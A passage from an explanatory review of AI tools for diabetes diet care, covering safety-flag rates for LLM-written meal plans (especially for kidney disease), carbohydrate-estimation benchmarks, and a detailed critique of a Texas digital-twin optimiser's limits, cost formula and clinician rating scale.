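| Trendyol-LLM-7B | 27% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 61% / 66% |

The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covered 81 to 92% of the weighted checklist but fully resolved only 57 to 89% of the conflicts. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gave no credit for partly resolved conflicts but half credit for other partly met items. Overall coverage can also hide weakness on conflicts, since the English answers from all nine models covered 71% of the checklist both for patients with one condition and for those with a conflicting pair of conditions.

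An answer received a safety-critical flag when most of its judges found at least one recommendation that could seriously harm the patient. The judges flagged 5 to 8% of answers from the GPT and Claude models, and 51 to 80% of answers from Llama and the two small models adapted to Turkish, Cosmos and Trendyol. A clinic may prefer a small model that runs on its own computers, because patient records then never leave the building, but these results give no reason to expect such a model to be as safe as the larger commercial ones. The researchers ran the commercial models at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better with more computation.

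The judges agreed well on checklist items, but they were unanimous about whether an answer deserved a safety-critical flag in only 45% of cases. As a check, the dietitian rated 24 answers without knowing which model had written them. She agreed with the panel on 271 of 300 checklist items. She considered eight answers safety-critical, and the panel had flagged all eight, along with one that she rated as a minor problem. With so few cases, the panel's true detection rate could be as low as 63%. Because she had approved the rules, her agreement shows that the judges applied them as she would, but it is weaker evidence that the rules are right.

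### Kidney disease, SGLT2 inhibitors and fasting

The stronger models had most trouble with kidney disease. Among the five proprietary models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 97 of the 135 flagged answers concerned patients with kidney disease, who made up only 24 of the 76 cases. About 34% of the answers for these patients were flagged, compared with 6% for everyone else. The judges objected to energy, fluid and protein targets, potassium advice, and drug interactions. Göz and colleagues therefore advise dietitians to check kidney targets and conflicting recommendations first.

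In 11 of the 24 kidney cases, the stated level of kidney function did not match the stated blood creatinine, a waste product that laboratories measure to estimate kidney function. A model that relied on the creatinine could have judged the disease milder or more severe than the answer key did.

Eight of the 24 patients also had diabetes, but the study gives no separate safety results for them. The diets recommended for diabetes and kidney disease conflict over individual foods as well as daily totals. Diabetes guidelines recommend whole grains and legumes, which contain potassium and phosphorus that a person with kidney disease may have to limit.

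Thirteen patients took an SGLT2 inhibitor, and the study has no separate results for them either. Its carbohydrate target for type 2 diabetes was 45 to 60% of calories, and nobody asked the models for a ketogenic diet, so the results don't show whether a model would refuse to write one for a patient who takes an SGLT2 inhibitor such as dapagliflozin.

Another 12 patients planned to fast during Ramadan. The judges scored how well the Turkish answers were adapted to the fast, giving the proprietary models between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5 and the two Turkish-adapted models less than 1.4. But this score was part of a rating of cultural fit, and the researchers don't report how often the answers followed their safety rules for fasting, which included warnings about dehydration for patients with kidney disease or gout.

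### Answers that match or beat those of professionals

AI does better in comparisons of written answers to patients' questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026), six senior British diabetes specialists answered 144 questions about 12 cases, each based on a recording from a glucose monitor. A GPT-5.1 system answered the same questions using passages from guidelines and patient education material. The specialists then rated the answers without knowing their source, and none rated their own.

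The AI answers averaged 4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for the specialists' answers. The AI answers scored higher on clinical accuracy, and their lead was larger on empathy and practical next steps. Safety was about equal, with three ratings of major concern out of 432 for each set of answers.

Some features of the study weaken the comparison. The specialists' answers averaged 73 words, well below the suggested 150 to 250, while the AI answers averaged 211. The difference in scores remained after statistical adjustment for length, but busy specialists may have put less effort into an exercise than they would for a patient. Raters guessed the source of an answer correctly 81% of the time and agreed very little about clinical accuracy.

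Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson, in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses* (2026), found a wider gap. They gave ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, 100 nutrition questions that dietitians had answered on public websites. Other dietitians rated the quality of the AI answers at 4.48 out of 5 on average and the dietitians' answers at 2.56. However, four of the raters saw only AI answers and another four saw only human ones, so the second group may have been stricter. The dietitians' answers were easier to read.

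Some evidence from real patients is also favourable. AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes a six-month randomised trial in which AI recommendations for insulin doses controlled glucose about as well as doctors' recommendations did. The trial tested insulin dosing, so it doesn't show that AI can write a safe menu.

### Estimating carbohydrate from a description

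Models can also estimate the carbohydrate in a meal that a person has already chosen. Hua, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) created *NutriBench* to test this skill, and its first version has 11,857 meal descriptions from 11 countries. Each description includes serving sizes (*NutriMLLM*, 2026), so a patient who types only "a bowl of rice" gives the model less information than the test does.

A carbohydrate estimate usually counts as correct if it is off by no more than 7.5 g, a standard that Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) describe as conservative in *From Critic to Confidence*. In the best published result for GPT-4o, 66.8% of estimates were correct and the average error was 8.6 g. *Nutrition Data Infrastructure for the AI Era* (2026) reports 84.6% correct and an average error of 4.3 g for a tool that matches each meal description to entries in a food database. The tool could not handle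 3.6% of the meals, mostly foreign ones. For a person who needs one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, these average errors would change the dose by nearly one unit with GPT-4o and by less than half a unit with the database tool.

Small models make larger errors. Dhaliwal and colleagues tested two without special training for the task and found average errors of 15 and 18 g. On a separate set of meals described in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic, the errors rose to 28 and 32 g, or about three units of insulin at the same ratio. Training that rewarded smaller errors reduced the average error on the English test to 10–12 g. It also produced a confidence score, which could help people decide which estimates to check.

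People also make mistakes when they estimate carbohydrate. According to AJMC, Yao Qin, who leads the NutriBench team, reported that the AI worked faster than dietitians and matched or exceeded their accuracy, particularly when the dietitians had no reference material. Her team was evaluating its own tool and only simulated the effect on blood glucose. Qin, who has type 1 diabetes, also said that she often guesses instead of counting. For patients who do the same, an estimate that is 8 g off may be an improvement.

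### Why good answers and poor menus coexist

A model's training text contains many good answers to common questions, such as whether lentils suit a person with diabetes. But the foods and portions in an 1,800 kcal menu have to add up to that total, and without a calculator, a model can write a total that looks plausible and is wrong. Small errors in the same direction also accumulate. If each of six meals and snacks is 35 kcal short, the day is 210 kcal short, about the average gap that Karakas and colleagues found.

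*Generative AI in Precision Nutrition* (Abdur Rahman, Dedousis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, notes that experts consider unmodified LLMs poorly suited to strict arithmetic and safety checks. The LLM in the British study, GPT-5.1, avoided much of this work. Ordinary code calculated the glucose figures before the model received them, and its instructions prohibited it from recommending changes to drug doses. The system's high ratings are therefore good evidence for using an LLM to explain numbers that another program has calculated.

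Göz and colleagues had judges compare each model's stated targets with the answer key, but they do not describe anyone adding up the foods in the menus. An answer could therefore earn full marks for a protein target of 50 g even if its menu contained 80 g. Karakas and colleagues did add up the foods, but in menus from older models. It is still unknown whether the newest models write menus that match their own targets.

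A food database and a calculator could correct many of these arithmetic errors. They would not have fixed GPT-6 Luna's plan for the woman with obesity and kidney disease, because the plan was based on the wrong energy target.

### What these tests cannot show about injury

Nobody ate the menus in these studies, so a safety flag is an opinion that the advice could harm a patient. A flag rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of patients would come to harm. The rate of actual harm could be lower, since people often ignore diet advice and some of the flagged targets were only slightly wrong. It could also be higher, because the fictional patients came with full lists of diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, while real patients' histories are often incomplete.

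The samples are also too small to rule out uncommon errors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together wrote 48 Turkish answers for patients with a single condition, and the judges flagged none of them. The true rate of flagged answers could still be as high as about 6%.

Rare emergencies would be hard to detect even in a trial with real patients. Among people taking SGLT2 inhibitors for type 2 diabetes, the upper estimate for ketoacidosis is about 5 cases per 1,000 patients a year. At that rate, a year-long trial with 100 of these patients would have 0.5 cases on average. If the AI's diet advice doubled the risk, the average would be one case, too few to distinguish from chance.

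Göz and colleagues asked each model for only one answer per case and language, so their results don't capture the added risk of daily use. If a system wrote a new plan every day and 5% of its plans should be flagged, a patient would receive one such plan every 20 days on average. But the errors would probably cluster in certain patients, such as those with kidney disease, who could receive the same wrong protein target every day for months.

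## How do clinicians turn safety limits into rules for a model?

A dietitian can tell a patient to keep carbohydrate low and avoid hypoglycaemia, but a program needs these limits as numbers. Someone has to name each quantity and its unit, set a lowest and a highest value, and decide what happens when a plan falls outside that range. In the Texas trial, nurses and nutritionists helped set the ranges within which the program searched for each day's plan. Staff also had a separate table of boundaries for judging the result. The ranges and boundaries differ in several places, and the printed formula for ranking plans does not match the goals that Faruqui and colleagues describe.

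### The forecasting model

The digital twin's neural network has three hidden layers, which are successive rounds of calculation between a person's daily records and the forecast for the next day. During training, software compares the network's forecasts with the recorded values and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors.

A network like this usually needs a lot of data, but each patient adds only about one record a day. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Digital Twin to Extend Virtual Precision Diabetes Care Between Visits* reports 6,467 data points in all. The researchers therefore trained one network on records from all the patients, then trained it further for each of the four diet and kidney-disease groups. This technique, called transfer learning, lets the network for a small group start from patterns found across all the patients.

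Some of the groups must have been very small. The participants came from a larger trial. In its protocol, *A technology assisted precision ketogenic diet intervention for cardio-renal-metabolic health*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) planned to enrol only ten people with both type 2 diabetes and kidney disease, or about five for each diet.

Faruqui and colleagues do not list drugs among their network's inputs. If two patients have the same meals and readings but one started a sulfonylurea yesterday, the network gives both the same forecast. Weekly retraining could pick up some of the drug's effect, but only after the drug has changed the readings. *Personalized nutrition in type 2 diabetes remission* describes a diet system that does take the type and dose of each glucose-lowering drug as inputs, including SGLT2 inhibitors. Those inputs should improve a glucose forecast, but they would not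 make a ketogenic plan safe for someone on an SGLT2 inhibitor, so the clinician still needs a separate rule that blocks the combination.

The forecast also covers very little of the day. Du and colleagues asked participants with diabetes to measure their fasting glucose once a day, so the network was probably predicting the next morning's reading. It could predict that reading correctly and still miss a fall to 55 mg/dL the afternoon before.

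### How the search finds a plan

The optimiser uses particle swarm optimisation. Each candidate plan, or particle, is a list of numbers such as grams of carbohydrate, fat, fibre and protein. The particles start at random points within the permitted ranges. After each round of forecasts, the program moves every particle towards both its own best plan so far and the best plan so far from any particle. It stops when the plans no longer improve or after a set number of rounds.

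The standard rule for each move is:

new velocity = w × old velocity + a × (own best − current value) + b × (swarm's best − current value)

new value = current value + new velocity

The weight w controls how much of its previous velocity a particle keeps, while a and b, which include a random element, control how strongly its own best plan and the swarm's best plan pull on it. Suppose a particle is at 40 g of carbohydrate with a velocity of −2, its own best plan had 35 g, the swarm's best had 30 g, and w, a and b are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The new velocity is −1 − 2 − 6 = −9, so the particle moves to 31 g. Fat, fibre, protein and activity are updated in the same way at the same time.

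Faruqui and colleagues chose this method partly because it needs only a score for each plan, not an equation for how the score changes with each nutrient. That makes it easy to attach to a neural network. But it doesn't guarantee the best possible plan, and two runs on the same morning can produce different plans. The paper doesn't report the number of particles, the values of w, a and b, or the number of rounds.

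If the range starts at 20 g and a move would take carbohydrate to 17 g, the program can put the particle back at 20 g or discard it. Either way, the program can't produce a plan outside the range, so these ranges are hard limits.

### The search ranges

The general ranges, in grams a day, were as follows.

| Nutrient | Ketogenic diet | Low-fat diet |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 20–50 | 195–300 |
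| Fat | 90–200 | 20–55 |
| Fibre | 20–50 | 20–50 |
| Protein | 30–110 | 100–160 |

These ranges also keep an optimiser that tries to lower weight and glucose from recommending a near-fast. At 4 kcal per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 kcal per gram of fat, the lowest daily intake they allow is 1,010 kcal on the ketogenic diet and 1,360 kcal on the low-fat diet.

The carbohydrate row is less clear. Faruqui and colleagues' boundary table gives the range as 20–50 g of *net* carbohydrate, but their keto ratio formula subtracts fibre from carbohydrate, so "carbohydrate" in the search should mean the total. If it does, a ketogenic plan has at most 50 g of total carbohydrate and at least 20 g of fibre, which leaves no more than 30 g net. If the search uses net carbohydrate instead, the formula subtracts the fibre twice.

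Under the first reading, the ranges also permit impossible combinations of nutrients. A plan could have 20 g of carbohydrate and 50 g of fibre, although fibre is part of carbohydrate. If it also had 30 g of protein, calculating the keto ratio would mean dividing by 20 − 50 + 30, which is zero. Adding a rule that fibre can't exceed total carbohydrate would prevent this.

Protein is a concern for the patients with kidney disease. The protein range for the low-fat diet starts at 100 g. That is 1.25 g per kilogram for someone who weighs 80 kg, well above the 0.8 g per kilogram that guidelines for diabetic kidney disease use as a reference. Staff could adapt the ranges to a patient's condition, but the paper doesn't give the adapted values. Neither the ranges nor the boundaries cover potassium.

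### The "hard" boundaries

Faruqui and colleagues call the limits in their other table "hard" boundaries and rank each by importance.

| Quantity | Ketogenic diet | Low-fat diet |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 20–50 g net (very important) | Under 65% of energy (moderate) |
| Keto ratio | At least 1.5 (very important) | None |
| Blood glucose | 70–130 mg/dL (very important) | 70–130 mg/dL (very important) |
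| Weight | Within 5 lb (very important) | Within 5 lb (very important) |
| Energy eaten | Below the person's calorie goal (moderate) | Below the person's calorie goal (very important) |
| Protein | At least the person's minimum (moderate) | At least the person's minimum (moderate) |
| Fat | At least the person's minimum (moderate) | Below the person's maximum (very important) |
| Blood ketones | At least 0.5 mmol/L (moderate) | None |
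| Activity energy | Under energy eaten plus 500 kcal (low) | Under energy eaten plus 500 kcal (low) |
| Steps | At least 6,000 (low) | At least 6,000 (low) |

According to the paper, suggestions had to meet these boundaries. In the published workflow, however, staff checked each suggestion against the table after the search had finished, and a missed boundary led to a worse rating and a larger penalty in the model. This soft penalty becomes a hard limit only if someone also withholds the plan.

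The table gives no reference weight for "within 5 lb". It can't be the starting weight, because the paper sets a goal of losing 20% of that weight, or 40 lb for someone who starts at 200 lb. If it is the previous day's weight, the limit would catch only a very large error in the forecast.

The limit on activity energy caps the daily energy deficit, and so slows weight loss, only if "activity energy" includes what the body uses at rest. Otherwise, a plan could pass with a deficit of 1,400 kcal, for example if a person eats 1,100 kcal, uses 1,500 at rest and burns 1,000 through activity.

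### Plans that pass one set of limits and fail the other

A low-fat daily plan with 300 g of carbohydrate, 20 g of fat and 100 g of protein is within every search range. It contains 1,780 kcal, of which 1,200 come from carbohydrate, 180 from fat and 400 from protein. Carbohydrate supplies 67% of the calories, above the 65% boundary, so the search could return a plan that staff would have to mark down.

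The gap is wider for the ketogenic ranges. A day with 50 g of net carbohydrate, 90 g of fat and 110 g of protein has a keto ratio of 90 ÷ (50 + 110), or 0.56, which is below the boundary of 1.5. Fat supplies 56% of the energy in this plan, compared with 77% at a ratio of 1.5. The plan is low in carbohydrate and high in protein, and may not produce much ketosis.

The trial's registration, a public record of the researchers' plans, also gives figures for the diet. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Metabolism of Low Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diet*, the low-fat group was to get 26–44% of its energy from carbohydrate. The optimiser's ranges allow a minimum of 41%, and a plan in the middle of every range has 54%. Most of the low-fat plans the optimiser can choose therefore have more carbohydrate than the registered diet.

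The ketogenic targets aren't entirely consistent either. Du and colleagues set a ratio of 1.5 and fat at about 70–80% of energy. At 70%, the ratio is only about 1.0, so a dietitian could write a plan that meets the fat target but misses the ratio target.

Most of these gaps arise because the ranges limit each nutrient separately, while a ratio or a percentage depends on several nutrients together. A programmer could add the missing rules to the search directly:

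- fat ≥ 1.5 × (net carbohydrate + protein), for the ketogenic diet;
- 4 × carbohydrate < 0.65 × total energy, for the low-fat diet.

The program could check each plan against both limits before it forecasts anything, so the reviewer would never see a plan that broke either one. The clinicians would first have to agree on the numbers for those limits.

The paper's only worked example shows why a program should also recalculate the totals. The system suggested 30 g of net carbohydrate, 135 g of fat and 60 g of protein to a person on the ketogenic diet. The keto ratio by the paper's formula is 135 ÷ 90, or 1.5, but the table gives 1.2. These amounts contain about 1,575 kcal, but the table gives 1,064, the same figure as for the person's previous day. A reviewer who compared 1,064 with a calorie goal of 1,300 would approve a plan that exceeds the goal by about 275 kcal.

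A plan can also exceed its limits when it is turned into specific foods and servings. The team chose these with linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of quantities under limits such as a maximum total. The published sample plan offers one to two cups of milk, or a milk substitute of the patient's choice. Each cup of milk has about 12 g of carbohydrate, nearly a quarter of a 50 g limit, and a sweetened substitute could have more. The paper doesn't identify the diet this plan was for, though the sausage, oil and cream suggest the ketogenic one. A carbohydrate limit has to apply to the final message, assuming the largest serving of every option.

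### The formula that ranks the plans

Within the search ranges, the optimiser looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. For a single forecast, the printed objective function is:

cost = λ₁ × m₁ × G + λ₂ × m₂ × W + λ₃ × m₃ × (1.5 − K)

G is the predicted glucose, W is the predicted weight and K is the keto ratio. Each m is a penalty from 1 to 1,000 that a nurse assigns. Each λ is a switch that is either 1 or 0, and at 0 its term costs nothing. The switches turn off under these conditions:

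- **Glucose (λ₁):** when the prediction is between 70 and 130 mg/dL.
- **Weight (λ₂):** when the predicted weight is no higher than the current weight, or equals the goal weight.
- **Keto ratio (λ₃):** when the person is in the ketogenic group, or when 1.5 − K is zero or more.

The glucose term works as long as at least one plan has a predicted glucose value inside the target range, because the term is zero for that plan. Outside the range, the term equals the glucose value itself, so a lower prediction always scores better. The table sets the penalty m₁ to 1 and compares the term as printed with the distance from the target range.

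| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Cost as printed | Distance from 70–130 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 131 | 131 | 1 |
| 140 | 140 | 10 |
| 200 | 200 | 70 |

If two otherwise equal plans lead to glucose forecasts of 50 and 140, the optimiser picks the plan with the forecast of 50. A glucose of 140 is only slightly above the range, but a person at 50 needs treatment at once. A program that minimised the forecast's distance from the range would pick the plan with the forecast of 140, and a more cautious one would also multiply distances below 70 by a large number.

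A nurse could offset the fault by making the penalty for the low forecast more than 2.8 times the penalty for the high one. But the nurses assigned their scores after each evaluation phase, so all the plans in one search seem to have shared the same penalty. Faruqui and colleagues suggest that a later version could use a lookup table in which a nurse sets a penalty for each glucose range. The nurse could then set a penalty of 1,000 for any glucose value below 70 before the search starts.

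The weight term penalises weight gain but doesn't favour weight loss. For someone who weighs 200 lb, a forecast of 199 and a forecast of 190 both carry no penalty. The text describes a switch to maintaining weight once a person reaches their goal, but the formula still doesn't penalise further loss. The goal itself is uncertain. Four people who received the daily messages reached their assigned goals, yet the largest loss was 14.8% of body weight, so their goals must have been lower than the printed 20%.

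The keto ratio term never applies to anyone. One condition switches it off for the ketogenic group, the only people who need it, and the other switches it off for any ratio of 1.5 or less, which includes every plan within the low-fat ranges, where the highest ratio is about 0.2. As a result, every ketogenic plan with a predicted glucose in range and no predicted weight gain scores zero. Among these plans, one with a ratio of 1.5 scores no better than one with 0.6, and a nurse's penalty has no effect because it multiplies a score of zero.

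These may well be misprints. According to the text, people on the ketogenic diet need a ratio of 1.5 or higher, and the formula would enforce this if the term switched off for the *low-fat* group and for ratios of 1.5 or *more*. The worked example also suggests a misprint, because its ratio of exactly 1.5 would be an odd coincidence if nothing in the program pushed the ratio toward that value. Even the corrected term would be weak. A ratio of 0.5 would add 1 times its penalty to the total, while a glucose of 131 adds 131 times its own, so the nurse would need to set a far larger penalty on the ratio for it to have any influence.

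These checks apply only to the printed formula. The paper does not include the code, which may have been correct. Faruqui and colleagues submitted the paper to *JMIR Formative Research* in March 2024, but the journal stopped considering it that June, so the 2024 version remains a preprint without peer review. The printed formula is not a safe starting point for a clinic that wants to copy the method.

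### A ketone limit with no upper end

The boundary for blood ketones has a minimum of 0.5 mmol/L and no maximum. A value of 0.3 fails because the person is probably not in ketosis. A value of 6 passes, although it is twice the level at which doctors begin to consider ketoacidosis. The boundary therefore shows whether the diet is working, but not whether it has become dangerous. The keto ratio also has a minimum but no maximum, and the search ranges permit ratios of 4 or more.

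Du and colleagues also reduced this risk by excluding people with type 1 diabetes, people taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding from the trial. Ketoacidosis is most likely in these groups, and excluding them is more reliable than trying to detect it later.

The exclusions leave some gaps. The protocol doesn't exclude people who take insulin or a sulfonylurea, who could develop hypoglycaemia when they cut carbohydrate. Participants discuss possible changes to their medicines with their own primary care provider. The researchers also knowingly enrolled people with early-stage kidney disease, for whom the American Diabetes Association does not recommend very-low-carbohydrate diets. They cite a study in which obese patients with mild kidney failure lost weight on a ketogenic diet for three months without a change in kidney function.

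Other studies use different exclusion rules. *Characterization of a high-resolution breath acetone meter for ketosis monitoring*, a 14-day study that didn't change anyone's diet, excluded people with insulin-dependent type 2 diabetes and anyone who had ever had ketoacidosis. *Testing a very low-carbohydrate adaption of the Diabetes Prevention Program*, the protocol for a trial in people with prediabetes, removes any participant who starts an SGLT2 inhibitor during the trial. The Texas protocol applies its SGLT2 rule at enrolment and has no equivalent rule for participants who start the drug later.

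The Texas participants on the ketogenic diet measured their ketones with a home meter every day for two weeks and then twice a week, with a target of 0.5 to 3 mmol/L. Du and colleagues describe this testing as a way to make sure that people reach and stay in ketosis. Unlike the model's boundary, their target has an upper end, but the protocol doesn't specify a reading at which a participant should stop the diet or call someone.

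The AI messages began after three months, when testing had already dropped to twice a week. Two staff members reviewed participants' tracking data weekly, and the principal investigators planned to meet a safety officer, a senior statistician, every three months. They would immediately report any adverse events that required a change to the trial. Ketoacidosis can develop within hours, so the schedule depended heavily on patients recognising that they were ill.

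The danger was probably low for most of these participants. *Digitally enhanced ketogenic diet versus low-fat diet for cardio-renal-metabolic health* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the larger trial, ketones at three months averaged only 0.2 mmol/L higher in the ketogenic group than in the low-fat group. Many people on the ketogenic diet may therefore have spent little time in ketosis. In the worked example, the system predicted that a person's ketones would rise from 0.2 to 2.4 mmol/L overnight, which looks doubtful given these results. Faruqui and colleagues publish no figures on how accurate the ketone forecasts were.

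A safer rule would use the measured value. A clinic could keep 0.5 mmol/L as a sign that the diet is working and add a separate upper limit, with a named person to call when a reading exceeds it. A model's forecast should not override that limit.

### Limits on food and limits on forecasts

A program can check a limit on food by adding up the plan, but a limit of 70 to 130 mg/dL on predicted glucose is only as reliable as the prediction. Faruqui and colleagues measured the prediction's accuracy with the Clarke error grid, which William Clarke and colleagues published in 1987 for judging home glucose meters. The grid compares each estimate with the true value and sorts the pairs into five zones, from A to E. An estimate is in zone A if it is within 20% of the true value, or if both are below 70 mg/dL. Errors in zone B are larger but shouldn't lead to harmful treatment, while errors in zones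 C to E could.

The table gives the share of forecasts in zone A during the month after the three-month training period. One alternative the researchers tested, gradient boosting, combines many small decision trees. They report the same result for it in all four groups.

| Patients | Neural network | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Ketogenic diet, no kidney disease | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Ketogenic diet, kidney disease | 87.9% | 84.4% |
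| Low-fat diet, no kidney disease | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Low-fat diet, kidney disease | 84.9% | 84.4% |

Faruqui and colleagues consider the neural network the best of the methods, but it did worse than gradient boosting for people without kidney disease who were on the ketogenic diet. Transfer learning changed the network's results by less than one percentage point in every group. The researchers didn't compare the network with the simplest forecast, that tomorrow's glucose will equal today's. In people whose fasting glucose is steady, that forecast might often be in zone A too.

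Zone A allows large errors. When the forecast is 110 mg/dL, as in the worked example, it counts as accurate if the true value is anywhere from about 92 to 137. A forecast of 75 is within the safe range and stays in zone A even if the true value is 63, which is hypoglycaemia.

A developer can allow for this by tightening the limit. If forecasts are within 20% of the true value, a forecast has to be between 84 and 104 to keep the true value between 70 and 130. Many more plans would fail under this narrower range.

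Even that margin protects only the forecasts in zone A. The other 12 to 20% would amount to 11 to 18 days in a three-month programme. Faruqui and colleagues don't report how many of those forecasts were in the harmless zone B and how many in the dangerous zones. They also don't give separate results for low glucose, which may have been too rare among these patients to test.

The optimiser makes the problem worse because it relies on predictions for diets that people may never have eaten, whereas the network's accuracy was measured on days when people chose their own food. In the worked example, the optimiser raised the person's fat intake from 45 to 135 g and cut protein from 104 to 60 g. If few people in the training data had eaten like that, the network had little basis for its prediction.

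The search also tends to choose a plan whose forecast is more optimistic than the network's average error would suggest. Suppose 50 plans would all lead to a true glucose of 140, and the network's forecasts for them range from 115 to 165. Under the printed formula, the optimiser picks one of the plans with a forecast of 130 or less, and each of those forecasts is too low by at least 10. A fair test would compare predicted and actual glucose in people who followed the suggested plan, but the paper does not report one.

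### GlucoGoalie puts the rules after the model

Researchers at Columbia University designed GlucoGoalie, a phone app for people with type 2 diabetes. Its model looks for patterns in a person's own meals instead of searching for a plan, and rules written with diabetes educators determine whether a pattern warrants advice. Mitchell (2021) explains the process in *Enabling Automated, Conversational Health Coaching with Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

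A user photographs and describes each meal and enters glucose readings from before and two hours after it. Dietitians estimate the meal's carbohydrate, protein and fat. Once the user has logged at least eight meals, a statistical model estimates how much their glucose tends to rise with different amounts of each nutrient. The model can fit curved relationships, and a mistyped reading distorts it less than it would an ordinary linear regression. It also gives the uncertainty of its estimates, which matters when there are only a few dozen meals of data.

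The educators' rules came out of ten working sessions and do three jobs:

- **They ignore small effects.** The app suggests a goal only if the expected rise in glucose is above 40 mg/dL.
- **They fix the form of the advice.** A goal can increase a nutrient, decrease it, or replace one nutrient with another.
- **They remove extreme suggestions.** The educators noticed that the model could produce a goal such as 100 g of fat in one meal, so the team added limits from general nutrition guidelines.

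One resulting goal is to reduce high-carbohydrate lunches to two and a half "carb choices", or about 38 g of carbohydrate. The goal includes examples of foods that make up one choice. Users pick which goals to follow, and the app checks for new ones twice a week.

An error in the model does less damage in GlucoGoalie than in the Texas system. A wrong pattern can lead to an unhelpful goal for lunch, but it can't change a whole day's food, and an educator can trace the goal back to a pattern, a threshold and a template. The same design makes GlucoGoalie less precise. It can't balance carbohydrate, fat and protein across a day, which a ketogenic diet requires.

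Like the Texas boundaries, the app's limits on extreme suggestions don't account for a person's medication or other conditions. General nutrition guidelines describe healthy amounts for a population, so the app could still suggest a lunch with 38 g of carbohydrate to someone on a fixed dose of insulin, or extra protein to someone with kidney disease.

Patients also have to be able to act on a rule. *From Reflection to Action* (2021) reports a controlled experiment in which people with type 2 diabetes found the goals understandable and practical. But when people used the app for four weeks, the researchers found a tension between abstract goals and real meals, and concluded that fixed text was too ambiguous for complicated ideas. For example, a limit of two and a half carb choices is much harder to apply to a stew from a shared pot than to a plate of rice.

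Clinicians don't always have to write the rules from scratch. The pilot study *A new approach to integrating patient-generated data with expert knowledge* used decision-tree models of how experts set nutrition goals, which turned their judgement into a series of explicit questions.

Nutri uses expert rules to identify the main problems in a patient's recalled diet. The patient and provider then set a goal together during a routine visit, according to UT Austin's *Digital platform supports personalized diet goals in primary care for diabetes*. Sixteen primary care providers and 30 patients tested the system in Texas. Patients don't get daily advice this way, but if they agree to eat less carbohydrate, the prescriber can lower their insulin dose at the same visit.

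## How do clinicians rate a model's suggestions?

A rating turns a clinician's opinion of a plan into a grade or number that other people or a program can use. In the Texas trial, staff gave each suggestion one of four grades, and the matching score went back to the optimiser. In tests of a system called MetaPlate, dietitians scored meals for qualities such as portion size, and the developers used the dietitians' feedback to rewrite the model's instructions.

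### The Texas rating scale

Faruqui and colleagues ranked every boundary as very important, moderately important or of low importance. Staff checked a suggestion against the boundaries in that order and stopped at the first miss:

1. If it misses any very important boundary, it is rated Bad and scores 1,000.
2. If it misses a moderately important one, it is rated Okay and scores 500.
3. If it misses only a boundary of low importance, it is rated Good and scores 100.
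4. If it misses nothing, it is rated Very Good and scores 1.

A high score is bad because the optimiser uses it as a penalty. Staff set each person's boundaries after an in-person assessment at the start of the study, but the paper doesn't report those values.

The grade depends only on the most serious miss, regardless of its size. A glucose forecast of 131 mg/dL, which is 1 mg/dL over the boundary, scores 1,000, the same as a forecast of 250 or 45. A ketogenic plan that misses its protein, fat, energy and ketone boundaries scores 500.

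The gaps between the scores are also odd for a set of multipliers. The penalty for missing the step goal is 100 times the penalty for missing nothing, but the penalty for missing the glucose boundary is only twice the penalty for missing the protein minimum. If the scores are meant to keep the optimiser away from dangerous plans, the biggest jump should come at Bad.

The scale also mixes the accuracy of the model's forecasts with the quality of its suggestions. Faruqui and colleagues describe it as a rating of the AI's "prediction ability", but seven of the ten ketogenic boundaries concern the suggested food and activity, and three concern forecasts. Suppose a patient usually wakes with a glucose of 160 mg/dL, and the model forecasts 145 after a sensible dinner. The rating is Bad even if the forecast is right and the plan helps. An engineer who sees only the score can't tell whether to fix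 the forecasts or the food and activity suggestions.

### Rating the published example

The paper's one worked example concerns a person on the ketogenic diet. These are the published figures, including two that don't fit the nutrients.

| | Previous day | Suggested or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Net carbohydrate | 39 g | 30 g |
| Fat | 45.2 g | 135 g |
| Protein | 104.1 g | 60 g |
| Energy, as printed | 1,064 kcal | 1,064 kcal |
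| Keto ratio, as printed | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Steps | 5,253 | 6,000 |
| Glucose | 134 mg/dL | 110 mg/dL |
| Ketones | 0.2 mmol/L | 2.4 mmol/L |
| Weight | 199.2 lb | 197.6 lb |

The suggestion's nutrients give a keto ratio of 135 ÷ (30 + 60) = 1.5, which exactly meets the boundary. However, the suggestion lists the ratio as 1.2, which doesn't meet it. Because the ratio is a very important boundary, this error makes the whole suggestion Bad.

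One possible explanation is that someone used total carbohydrate instead of net in the divisor. If the plan had 22 g of fibre, its total carbohydrate would be 52 g and the ratio would be 135 ÷ 112, which rounds to 1.2. The example doesn't list fibre, so this is only a guess.

The energy figure is wrong by much more: it is printed as 1,064 kcal, but the suggested nutrients supply about 1,575 kcal. The printed figure roughly fits the previous day's food, whose net carbohydrate, fat and protein supply about 980 kcal, so someone may have copied it from that day's row.

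Energy has to stay below the person's calorie goal, a moderately important boundary on this diet. The paper doesn't give this person's goal. If it was 1,300 kcal, and the plan met the unpublished minimums for protein and fat, the rating would depend on which figures the reviewer used:

| Keto ratio | Energy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, as printed | Either figure | Bad (1,000) |
| 1.5, recalculated | 1,575 kcal, recalculated | Okay (500) |
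| 1.5, recalculated | 1,064 kcal, as printed | Very Good (1) |

Faruqui and colleagues don't report which rating this suggestion received.

A reviewer could have caught the energy error without a calculator, because fat had tripled while the calories stayed the same. The protein may also be too low. The plan has 60 g, but the usual minimum of 0.8 g per kilogram comes to 72 g for this person, who weighs about 90 kg. A minimum based on ideal weight might be lower.

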